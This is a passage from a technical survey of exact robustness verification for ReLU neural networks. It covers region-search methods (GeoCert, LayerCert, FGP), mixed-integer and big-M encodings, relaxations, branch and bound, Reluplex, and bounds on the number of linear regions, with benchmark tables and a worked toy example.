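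Lim and colleagues prove that the basic version of LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert when both order their queues by the same distance. They match each LayerCert program to a different GeoCert program that has all of its constraints and possibly more. (The proof excludes the coincidence that the closest adversarial example is exactly as far away as some region.)

The full version can also discard a parent region with everything inside it. It computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value for any input within the best distance so far from the seed. If a neuron is off in the parent's pattern, its output is 0, which makes the later intervals narrower. If the final interval for the right class's lead is entirely positive, the parent contains no adversarial example within that distance.

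LayerCert can also use CROWN, a certification method that finds an affine function lying below the lead everywhere in the ball. The decision boundary in the ball can only lie in the half-space where this function is 0 or less. LayerCert ignores facets outside this half-space and begins its search at the point in the half-space closest to the seed.

Lim and colleagues tested these methods on 12 networks that told 1 from 7, with 100 images each. The searches ended when they found the exact ℓ∞ distance or had proved that it was at least 0.3. Three of the networks give a fair picture. Each cell shows the average number of linear programs and the average time:

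| Hidden layers | GeoCert | GeoCert with Lipschitz term | Basic LayerCert | LayerCert with intervals and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 20 | 3,298; 212 s | 1,055; 90 s | 1,618; 63 s | 613; 23 s |
| Four of 20 | 275; 26 s | 155; 18 s | 112; 5.6 s | 67; 2.8 s |
| Three of 50 | 1,567; 410 s | 924; 317 s | 3,132; 240 s | 1,844; 128 s |

In the last row, LayerCert solves more programs than GeoCert because each image had a time limit of 1,800 seconds. All the methods ran out of time on at least one image for this network, and a faster method solves more programs before the limit, so the row doesn't contradict the theorem. The average times in this row are too low, because Lim and colleagues counted each unfinished search as 1,800 seconds.

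The network with four layers of 20 neurons was much easier than the one with three, although it had more neurons. The difficulty depends on how many regions lie between the seed and the decision boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) similarly attributes it, in an appendix on ReLU networks, to the number of relevant regions and the way their boundary pieces fit together.

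Under ℓ2, LayerCert's speed advantage over GeoCert was sometimes larger. With three layers of 50 neurons, GeoCert took 168 seconds on average and the full LayerCert took 7. Some of this difference came from the software, because the two faster solvers often failed on the quadratic programs and a much slower one was needed. Lim and colleagues did not compare LayerCert with a mixed-integer program, so their results don't show which is faster.

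### Projections without programs

GeoCert and LayerCert spend most of their computation time solving optimization programs. The FGP algorithm, from *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020), doesn't solve any. It handles a simpler problem, checking whether the network gives the same label to every input within a fixed radius of the seed.

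FGP uses the distance to the hyperplane containing a facet instead of the distance to the facet itself. Computing this distance takes a single division once the weights of the region's affine map are known, and a graphics processor can do it for many regions at once. FGP opens every region whose hyperplane is within the radius. Since a hyperplane is never farther away than the facet on it, this includes every region that the ball touches, and it may include others.

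In each region, FGP treats the decision boundary the same way. If the boundary's hyperplane is within the radius, FGP finds the hyperplane's closest point to the seed and runs the network on it. There are three possible results:

- If the point is adversarial, FGP reports that the network is not robust at the seed.
- If the point still has the right label, FGP reports "unknown". The boundary inside the region might or might not come within the radius.
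- If FGP has been through all the regions and no boundary hyperplane was within the radius, it reports that the network is robust.

The first and last answers are always correct. The seven-region network shows how "unknown" can arise. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2.5, FGP opens region 101 because the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 is only 2 away, although the region itself is 3 away. In that region, A − B = x₂ − 1, so the boundary's hyperplane is x₂ = 1, at distance 1. The closest point on it is (0, 1), which the network correctly labels A. So if FGP opens 101 before 110, it stops and reports "unknown".

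Fromherz and colleagues also tried a version that records the unclear boundary and continues searching. In the example, it would then find (1.5, 1.5) in region 110. Across four MNIST networks with 100 images each, this version reduced "unknown" answers from 40 to 15.

FGP was far faster than the exact methods under ℓ2. The table gives results for 100 test images per network at a radius of 0.25, with a limit of two minutes per image. An image counts as settled if the method proved it robust or found an adversarial example:

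| Data and hidden layers | FGP, median time (s) | FGP settled | FGP "unknown" | GeoCert, median time (s) | GeoCert settled | Mixed-integer program settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three of 20 | 0.012 | 95 | 4 | 10.99 | 91 | 67 |
| MNIST, nine of 20 | 7.389 | 60 | 3 | over 120 | 20 | 0 |
| MNIST, three of 40 | 6.712 | 60 | 3 | over 120 | 27 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, four of 200 | 0.025 | 95 | 4 | 54.85 | 59 | 0 |

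Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The network trained on it is the largest in the table but was among the easiest to search, because its training had pushed facets away from the training images.

The mixed-integer program did worse than GeoCert here, but it was faster in Jordan and colleagues' tests. The norm can't fully explain the difference, because the program was faster there under ℓ2 too. But the networks in those tests were smaller, distinguished only two digits and were trained differently. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on the network.

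Fromherz and colleagues also ran FGP on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that was trained to keep its neurons stable. At a radius of 0.1, FGP reached a definite answer for all 100 images, in a median time of 0.058 seconds, and proved 86 of them robust. However, the network classified only 27 of those 86 correctly and gave the other 59 wrong labels that no change within that radius could alter.

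FGP is less useful under ℓ∞. Fromherz and colleagues compared it with ERAN, a verifier that starts with a fast relaxation and uses constraint solving when that fails. At a radius of 0.01, ERAN determined whether each image was robust on all six networks. FGP was faster on five of them but left between 4 and 8 images per network "unknown". On the MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons, ERAN found that five images were not robust, and FGP identified none of them. Fromherz and colleagues point out that a hyperplane can have many closest points under ℓ∞. FGP tests only one, which may not be adversarial even if another is.

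A variant of FGP uses a priority queue, as GeoCert does, to compute a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. It stops at the first boundary hyperplane it reaches, even if the closest point on that hyperplane is not adversarial. On three Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 neurons, its average ℓ2 bounds after a minute were 0.124, 0.134 and 0.083. Fast-Lin, a relaxation method, gave 0.078, 0.092 and 0.021 in under two seconds. The variant reached the exact distance on only four of 300 images.

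FGP could become a complete verifier by passing its unclear cases to a solver. Fromherz and colleagues suggest this but did not build it.

### Later region searches

A search can also be exact without visiting regions in order of distance. The search in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) starts at the seed's region and visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, going through the layers much as LayerCert does. It solves the single-region program in each region and keeps the closest solution. Whenever it finds a closer one, it shrinks the search area to a box around the seed with that distance as its radius. Once it has visited every region that overlaps the box, the solution it has kept is the closest adversarial example.

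In the seven-region network, the box has radius 3 after the method searches the seed's region and 1.5 after it searches region 110. The method only has to check whether each neighbouring region overlaps the box, so it doesn't need facet distances. However, it may visit many distant regions before it finds a good solution, and it has no rising lower bound to report if it stops early.

Most later work lists all the regions in a given area and does not look for the closest adversarial example. Stargalla and colleagues mention several algorithms that start from one region and spread to its neighbours, including one by Gaines and Bi. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) does this for networks that control machines. *FairProof* (2024), a system that certifies a network's fairness while keeping the network confidential, uses GeoCert to certify ℓ2 distances. Its version of GeoCert first computes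 all the network's regions, which is practical only for small networks.

The fastest method for listing regions is the newest. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, report that theirs is more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They use it to prove that control systems are stable, meaning that they settle back to their resting state. Two of its ideas could help in a search for adversarial examples:

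- **Parallel work.** The children of one parent region never overlap those of another, so separate processors can explore them without a shared list of visited regions. GeoCert's single queue makes this hard. Xu and colleagues' shrinking box would suit it better, because the processors would only have to share the best distance so far.
- **Neurons that switch together.** GeoCert's rule for crossing a facet assumes that exactly one neuron switches there. When several do, Hyperlyve changes all their states at once and so reaches the correct region.

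Hyperlyve would not be as fast on images, however, because it finds a region's facets with a geometric algorithm whose worst-case running time, for m hyperplanes and p inputs, grows like m to the power p/2. That is manageable for a pendulum with two inputs but infeasible for an image with 784 pixels. Yarbrough and colleagues themselves expect linear programs to be the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

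Mixed-integer programming remains a common way to compute exact distances on image-like inputs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), for example, uses it to compute the exact ℓ∞ distances that some of its test cases rely on.

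## How does a mixed-integer program cover all regions at once?

A mixed-integer program describes the whole network at once, whereas the searches described so far examine regions one by one. It adds a variable for each hidden neuron that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. The solver chooses the input and the activation pattern together.

### One neuron as four inequalities

Take a hidden neuron with input z and output h = max(0, z), and suppose we know numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input under consideration. Let s be the neuron's state, 0 or 1. Four linear inequalities then tie h to z:

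h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

There are two cases to check:

- If s = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z it gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The third inequality only requires h ≤ u, which is true anyway.
- If s = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last inequality only requires z ≥ l, which is also true anyway.

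In both cases h = max(0, z). Conversely, every z between l and u fits one of the two states, or both if z = 0. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this equivalence as a theorem and extends it to whole networks, provided all the bounds are valid.

Bounds that are too tight can give a wrong answer. In the seven-region network, the first neuron's input is x₁ + 1. Setting u = 2 for this neuron would exclude every input with x₁ > 1, including the closest adversarial example under ℓ∞, (1.5, 1.5), so the solver would report too large a distance. Bounds that are too wide never cause a wrong answer, but they can make the program very slow to solve. The encoding is usually called the "big-M" formulation because many versions use one large constant M in place of both −l and u.

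### The program for the whole network

To find the minimal adversarial distance, the solver minimises ‖x′ − x‖ over the input x′ and all the neurons' values z, h and s, subject to these constraints:

- Every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1.
- The layers are connected as in the network: h₀ = x′ and zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ.
- Every hidden neuron satisfies its four inequalities, with its own l and u, and its s is 0 or 1.
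- Some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

The search within a single region needed a separate linear program for each wrong class. Tjeng and colleagues handle all the wrong classes in one mixed-integer program by adding a variable for the highest wrong score. This variable must be at least as large as every wrong class's score, and it can't exceed the score of one class selected by an additional 0/1 variable per wrong class. The same method encodes max pooling. The norms need no further 0/1 variables, though ℓ2 makes the program a mixed-integer quadratic one.

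A variant of the program fixes the radius and minimises the correct class's lead. If the minimum is positive, no adversarial example exists within the radius. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, use this variant for networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. A safe state may have truly unsafe states nearby, so a change of label isn't always a mistake. They therefore also determine the correct label of each point the solver finds.

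### Each pattern gives one region's program

Suppose we set every s to match some activation pattern. By the two cases above, each neuron that is on then has z ≥ 0 and h = z, and each neuron that is off has z ≤ 0 and h = 0. That region's linear program has the same conditions when it is written with the hidden layers as variables. Nothing else in the mixed-integer program depends on the pattern, so fixing s reduces it to the region's linear program.

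If no input produces the pattern, as with 001 in the example, the conditions contradict each other and the program is infeasible.

Fixing the 0/1 variables therefore gives either one region's linear program or an infeasible program. The minimum of the mixed-integer program is thus the smallest of the regions' minimums, which is the minimal adversarial distance. In the example under ℓ∞, this distance is 1.5, the minimum for region 110.

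If the neuron bounds are valid only within some radius of the seed, the program must also keep x′ within that radius. It then finds the closest adversarial example within the radius or proves that there is none. A suitable radius is the distance from the seed to any adversarial example that an attack has found.

### What happens when a state can be a fraction

Trying every pattern would take up to 2ⁿ linear programs for n neurons. Solvers avoid most of them by first solving a relaxation, in which each s may be any number between 0 and 1. The relaxation is an ordinary linear program (or a quadratic one for ℓ2), and its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

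How much freedom does a fractional state give a neuron? For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive. As s increases, the limit u·s rises and the limit z − l·(1 − s) falls. The output h can be largest where the two are equal, which is at s = (z − l)/(u − l). So the relaxation allows any h with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along the two lower sides. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), Liao, Genest and colleagues give this short proof of what they call a folklore result. The triangle is also called the "Planet relaxation", as in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

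The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so the relaxation can be much less accurate when the bounds are wide. If l = −1,000 and u = 1,000, the relaxation allows a neuron whose input is 1 to output up to 500.5.

In the example, over all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance of 3 from the seed (0, 0), the three neurons' inputs range from −2 to 4, −4 to 2 and −10 to 2, so all three are unstable. At the seed, the first neuron's input is 1 and its true output is 1, but the triangle allows an output of up to 4·(1 + 2)/6 = 2. The second neuron's input is −1 and its true output is 0, but the triangle allows up to 2·(−1 + 4)/6 = 1. Score B is the first output plus three times the second, so it can reach 5 in the relaxation, while score A can stay at 4. The seed therefore counts as its own adversarial example in the relaxation, and the resulting lower bound on the distance is 0.

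### Branch and bound

When the relaxation leaves a gap like this, the solver fixes the neurons' states one at a time. This builds the same kind of tree of partly fixed patterns as in BaB-Attack, and the solver computes a relaxation for each branch. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, describe the rules for closing a branch. In terms of distance, there are three:

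- If the relaxation is infeasible, the branch contains no adversarial example.
- If its lower bound is at least the distance of an adversarial example already found, the branch can't improve on it.
- If every neuron in the relaxed solution has h = max(0, z), the solution is a real adversarial example and the best one in the branch.

Otherwise the solver splits the branch again. The splitting must end, because a branch with every state fixed is a single region's linear program, which is exact. Unlike BaB-Attack, an exact solver never drops a branch without a proof.

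In the example with radius 3, splitting the second neuron first makes sense because its relaxed output at the seed can be 1 too high, and score B multiplies that output by 3.

| States fixed | Lower bound | Relaxed solution | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0, 0) | Split the second neuron |
| Second off | 3 | (3, 0) | Real adversarial example at distance 3 |
| Second on | 1.36 | (1.36, 1.36) | Not a real one, so split the first neuron |
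| Second on, first on | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | Real adversarial example at distance 1.5 |
| Second on, first off | 2.33 | (−1, 2.33) | Close the branch, because 2.33 is above 1.5 |

After the third program, the solver has narrowed the distance to between 1.36 and 3. After the fifth, it has proved that the distance is 1.5. It never had to fix the third neuron's state, and the program with only the second neuron off covered regions 100, 000 and 101 at once.

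Like GeoCert, the solver can stop early and still report a valid range for the distance to the closest adversarial example. The upper bound is the distance to the closest one found so far, and the lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the open branches.

### Why tight neuron bounds matter

The solver needs only one program instead of the five above if it starts with tighter bounds. Suppose an attack has found the adversarial example (1.5, 1.5). Then the solver has to search only inputs within 1.5 of the seed, and the three neurons' inputs range from −0.5 to 2.5, from −2.5 to 0.5 and from −7 to −1. The third neuron is now stable, as it was in the GeoCert search, so its output is always 0 and it needs no 0/1 variable.

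The other two triangles have shrunk. If no input exceeds e, the first neuron's relaxed output is at most (5/6)(e + 1.5) and the second's is at most (1/6)(e + 1.5), so score B is at most (4/3)(e + 1.5). Score B has to reach 4, so e must be at least 1.5. This lower bound from the relaxation equals the distance of the known example, so no branching is needed to prove that this example is the closest.

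At an intermediate radius of 2, the third neuron is also stable, but the relaxation's bound is only 0.67, so the solver would still have to branch.

### How Tjeng and colleagues tighten the bounds

The more accurate methods for computing a neuron's bounds take longer. The fastest method is interval arithmetic. To find an upper bound on a neuron's input, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of the corresponding incoming value and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the products and the bias. This bound is exact in the first layer, where each pixel varies independently. In later layers it can be too loose, because it can combine values that never occur together.

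For example, let x range from −1 to 1, and let two neurons have inputs x and −x. Each output can reach 1, so interval arithmetic allows their sum to reach 2. But the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. A linear program over the relaxed network gives this tighter bound, because the triangles limit the outputs to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. If a neuron in the next layer takes this sum minus 1.5 as its input, interval arithmetic leaves it unstable, while the linear program shows that it is always off.

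Tjeng and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call progressive bounds tightening. They use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for the neurons it leaves unstable, because tighter bounds wouldn't improve the encoding of a stable neuron. One could also solve a mixed-integer program for each neuron's bounds. This gives the best possible bounds, but the time may grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the earlier layers. The solver can be stopped early, because the bound it has proved so far is always valid.

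Tjeng and colleagues also compute the bounds only for inputs within the radius around each test image, and they give each neuron separate values of l and u. By their account, earlier mixed-integer verifiers lacked one or both of these features. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) and Dutta and colleagues (2018) used symmetric bounds, −M and M, for each neuron. Fischetti and Jo (2018) used separate bounds but computed them for all valid inputs, not just those near the image.

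None of these earlier verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the differences by removing one feature at a time from their own program. The test used a small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 hidden neurons and asked whether each image had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Times are averages per image:

| Feature removed | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Total (s) | Branches explored, mean | Timed out |
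|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds only near the image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Starting with interval arithmetic roughly halves the total time and hardly affects the solving. Restricting the bounds to the image's neighbourhood makes the program about 16 times faster, even without counting the 3,593 seconds that the general bounds took to compute once. Separate lower and upper bounds make it about 1,300 times faster, because symmetric bounds can be much too loose. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −0.1 to 7, symmetric bounds stretch the range to −7 to 7. This makes the triangle 70 times larger, and the error carries over into the bounds of every later layer.

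These are estimates for one network that was trained to be easy to certify. The earlier verifiers might have compared differently on another.

### Unstable neurons and solving time

With the full method, the solver settled more than 95% of the images in this test without exploring a single branch, as it does in the example at radius 1.5. On five MNIST networks at the same radius, the time depended much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total:

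| Network | Training | Hidden neurons | Unstable, mean | Wrong classes ruled out, mean | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | Certified, by another relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

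The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long as the other. The fifth column counts the wrong classes that can be dropped before solving, because the bounds show that some other class always scores higher. The bounds ruled out no classes for the last network, which was the slowest despite having only 500 neurons.

A few images require far more search than average. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, the solver explored no branches for at least half of the images, more than 20,000 for the hardest 1%, and 50,360 for the hardest image.

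The largest network in these tests was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 hidden neurons, of which about 1,900 were unstable at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Verification took 15 seconds per image, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. Tjeng and colleagues said the network had several orders of magnitude more neurons than any complete verifier had handled before.

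The choice of solver also matters. On the network from the first table, Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image and resolved every image. The open-source solver Cbc took 18.9 seconds per image and could only narrow the robust test error to between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, also open-source, took 35.8 seconds and narrowed it to between 3.50% and 7.30%.

Removing small weights can also speed up the solver. In the slowest network of the second table, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, the solver's exact answers then apply to this slightly different network rather than the original.

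### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

Tjeng and colleagues report that their method found minimal ℓ∞ distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the leading complete verifier at the time. They took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper and did not run it themselves.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex can start from values that violate some constraints and then fix the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way, giving each neuron two variables, z and h, that may temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It repeatedly picks a violated bound or a mismatched pair and corrects it. It splits a neuron into two cases, on and off, only when necessary.

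In the example, this can avoid splitting altogether. Suppose Reluplex searches for an adversarial example within 1.5 of the seed and starts with x = (0, 0), first output 2.5, second output 0.5 and third output 0. Score B is then 2.5 + 3·0.5 = 4, which ties with A, so the class condition holds. But the first neuron's input is 1, which doesn't match its output of 2.5. Reluplex can repair this by raising the input to 2.5, which moves x₁ to 1.5. Repairing the second neuron likewise moves x₂ to 1.5. All input-output pairs now match, and (1.5, 1.5) is a real adversarial example.

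Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, while earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20. Among other things, they proved that small changes to certain inputs could not change the networks' advice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks.

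Reluplex answers yes-or-no questions, so finding a distance takes a binary search over many radii. Carlini and colleagues used it like this in 2017 to compute exact distances. Strong and colleagues instead built branch and bound into Marabou, Reluplex's successor, so that one run finds the minimum. They compared this version with the binary search and with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' program, with two hours per problem:

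| Smallest-change problems | MIPVerify solved | Marabou, binary search | Marabou, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on MNIST networks | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| 225 on ACAS Xu networks | 138 | 123 | 174 |

MIPVerify did best on images, and the new version of Marabou did best on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. In the ACAS Xu problems, the distance counted the change to just one input. For neurons with undetermined states, Strong and colleagues' method requires only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, plus fixed limits on each variable. Leaving out the triangle's sloping upper side makes each linear program simpler but can weaken the bounds a lot. At radius 1.5 in the example, the method would allow the outputs 2.5 and 0.5 at the seed, so the lower bound would drop from 1.5 back to 0.

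### Stronger formulations

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron that uses only z. But z is usually a sum of many inputs, and a relaxation that uses the inputs separately can be tighter. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a neuron whose input is z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 0), z is −0.5 and the output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of up to 0.25. The neuron's output never exceeds x₂/2 for inputs in this range, and adding this inequality to the relaxation forces the output at (1, 0) to be 0.

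The gap can be much larger with more inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, and half of them equal γ while the other half equal −γ. The true output is 0, and the tightest relaxation also gives 0, but the triangle allows values up to γn/2, which is 39.2 for 784 inputs with γ = 0.1. Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual formulation depends only on the value of the sum, not on the particular inputs that produce it.

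"Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks" derives all the inequalities needed for the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs vary independently within fixed limits. The solver can add these inequalities as needed, using a routine that looks for one that the current solution violates. The routine's running time is proportional to the number of inputs. In the paper's tests on MNIST networks, a few rounds of adding inequalities this way made Gurobi faster by orders of magnitude.

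Another version adds extra variables instead, but the number of new variables and constraints per neuron grows with the number of the neuron's inputs, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The survey also notes that even a perfect formulation of every neuron doesn't give a perfect formulation of the network, because the relaxation can still mix incompatible activation patterns.

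At radius 3, Anderson and colleagues' inequalities would leave the seven-region network's bound at 0. The first two neurons depend on one input each, so their triangles are already the tightest possible relaxations. The third neuron only helps class A, so the relaxation sets its output as low as possible, and a tighter upper limit on that output would change nothing. Only a smaller radius or branching raises the bound.

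### Excluding impossible patterns

Another way to strengthen the program is to exclude patterns that no input can produce. The usual encoding treats the neurons' states as independent. Seck and colleagues point out that this can be very wasteful, since with a two-dimensional input and thirty neurons, fewer than one in a million of the conceivable patterns can occur.

Stable neurons are the simplest case, because fixing one state removes half of the conceivable patterns. Other constraints involve several neurons. If one neuron's input is always below another's, the first can't be on while the second is off, so the first neuron's state is at most the second's. In the example, the third state is at most the sum of the first two. Seck and colleagues suggest that such constraints could make exact verification several orders of magnitude faster, but finding and modelling them was outside the scope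 of their paper.

How much such a constraint helps depends on whether the relaxation violates it, and in the example it doesn't. At radius 3, the seed is feasible in the relaxation with states ½, ½ and 0, which satisfy the constraint, so the lower bound would stay at 0. The constraint could at most rule out one infeasible linear program, which the branch-and-bound run above never reached. The tiny share of patterns that are possible is therefore a poor guide to the likely speed-up, since branch and bound discards most patterns in large groups anyway.

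### Recent work on the formulation

The plain big-M encoding is still common, which *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes to its simplicity. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also presents it as the simplest option, alongside Anderson and colleagues' formulation and Tsay and colleagues' formulation based on partitions of the variables. That paper applies the big-M encoding to a harder problem, in which an attacker has tampered with the training data. The weights are then variables too, and the constraints become quadratic because the weights multiply the neurons' outputs.

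Liao and colleagues keep the encoding but use 0/1 variables for only a few neurons at a time. They keep the triangles for the other neurons, so the result is a bound rather than an exact value. They go through the network layer by layer, solve one such program for each bound of each neuron, and use the improved bounds in the next layer. If K neurons are treated exactly, solving each program requires at most 2ᴷ linear programs, however large the network is.

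The method depends on choosing well which neurons to treat exactly. Liao and colleagues first solve the full relaxation and check how far each neuron's relaxed output is from its true output for the same input. They then choose neurons by estimating how much correcting this error would improve the bound they want. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 hidden neurons, this rule needed about 4 exact neurons to match the result that an older rule, based on weights and ranges, reached with 24.

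They also gave Gurobi the complete program for one difficult output of that network, with time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. The partial programs produced better bounds than the complete one at every time limit, and reached the same accuracy more than ten times faster. The complete program would eventually produce better bounds, but on a network of this size that may take very long. Even on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, it proved only 40% of the images robust with a limit of 10,000 seconds each, although attacks did not rule out that as many as 90% were.

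The newest attempt leaves the design of the formulation to a language model. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, have the model write a mixed-integer program as code, run it in Gurobi, and revise it in light of the solver's statistics. The process keeps the eight fastest versions and repeats this for five generations. One of their seven test problems is to find the closest adversarial example of a chosen wrong class under ℓ1. On the harder test networks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem, they report these results:

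| Formulation | Average time (s) | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5 | 71 |
| Standard with inequalities added by EvoCut | 67.6 | 73 |
| FormuEvo | 21.4 | 86 |

EvoCut is an earlier system in which a language model adds inequalities to an existing program. Here it added triangle inequalities, which made little difference.

FormuEvo's version is more than three times as fast as the standard one, but its main idea is not new. The standard version uses a single M for each neuron, computed over all valid inputs. FormuEvo's best version uses separate lower and upper bounds, as Tjeng and colleagues did in 2017, and also splits each input's change into an increase and a decrease. Yuan and colleagues cite Tjeng and colleagues' paper for the standard formulation, but the formulation they tested lacks the feature whose removal slowed that paper's program the most. The language model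 rediscovered a good idea without being told it, which is some evidence for the method, but the comparison doesn't show an improvement over the best formulation people had already written.

A better formulation alone is no longer enough to make a verifier the fastest. The 2026 survey reports that all the top tools in recent verification competitions are hybrids that don't rely solely on a compact mixed-integer program. They keep the tree of partly fixed patterns, but replace most of the linear programs with bounds that take less computation and run on graphics processors.

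## How many regions lie near an input, and can training make them fewer?

Exact methods slow down as the number of regions around the seed grows, because GeoCert and LayerCert have to search those regions and a mixed-integer solver has to branch on the neurons that switch on or off between them. The number of regions in the whole input space has simple bounds, but they are a poor guide to the number near a single image. Training greatly changes this local number, and some training methods reduce it on purpose so that a verifier can finish.

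### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, each neuron switches along a hyperplane. Let R(m, n) be the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make in n dimensions. Suppose m − 1 of them are in place and we add the last. The others cut this new hyperplane into at most R(m − 1, n − 1) pieces, because it has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

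R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1).

Working this out gives

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky, who published it in 1975. Hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position, which means that shifting them slightly doesn't change the number of regions.

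For the three lines of the seven-region network, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For twenty lines in a plane, it gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, the number mentioned earlier, so only about one in 5,000 of the 2²⁰ conceivable patterns can occur.

This reduction disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum then includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of up to 784 neurons can produce every pattern somewhere in the input space. Only the limits on pixel values exclude some of these patterns. Seck and colleagues use the figure of 211 to argue that most patterns are impossible, but for images that argument needs other evidence.

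### What depth can add

Later layers can multiply the number of regions by folding the input space. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give an example with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. The outputs of each layer combine into

F(x) = max(0, 4x) − max(0, 8x − 2) + max(0, 6.5x − 3.25) − max(0, 12.5x − 11.25).

As x goes from 0 to 1, F rises to 1, falls to 0, rises to 1 again and falls back to 0. It has four straight pieces, and the output on each covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The next layer applies F to this output, so it repeats the zigzag within each piece and makes 16 pieces. Five layers, with 20 neurons in total, make 4⁵ = 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can cut a line into at most 21.

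*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses this kind of folding in several dimensions. For ℓ hidden layers of w neurons each, with w at least n, some choice of weights produces at least

⌊w/n⌋ⁿ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ · R(w, n), with l = ℓ,

regions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number therefore grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Serra and colleagues found a slightly better construction, which replaces ⌊w/n⌋ with ⌊w/n⌋ + 1 if w is at least 3n.

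They also lowered the upper bound. Each layer cuts every existing region with at most w hyperplanes, which gives a bound of R(w, n) to the power ℓ. But if only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output there has at most k dimensions, and later layers can't cut it into more pieces than k dimensions allow. Serra and colleagues' bound takes this into account. It adds up the products

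C(w, j₁) · C(w, j₂) ⋯ C(w, jℓ)

over all lists of whole numbers in which each j is at most n and at most w minus any earlier j. Each j corresponds to a number of neurons that are off.

For a ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of ten neurons, the maximum number of linear regions lies between 72,576 and 175,616. If the same 30 neurons are in a single layer, the maximum is only 466.

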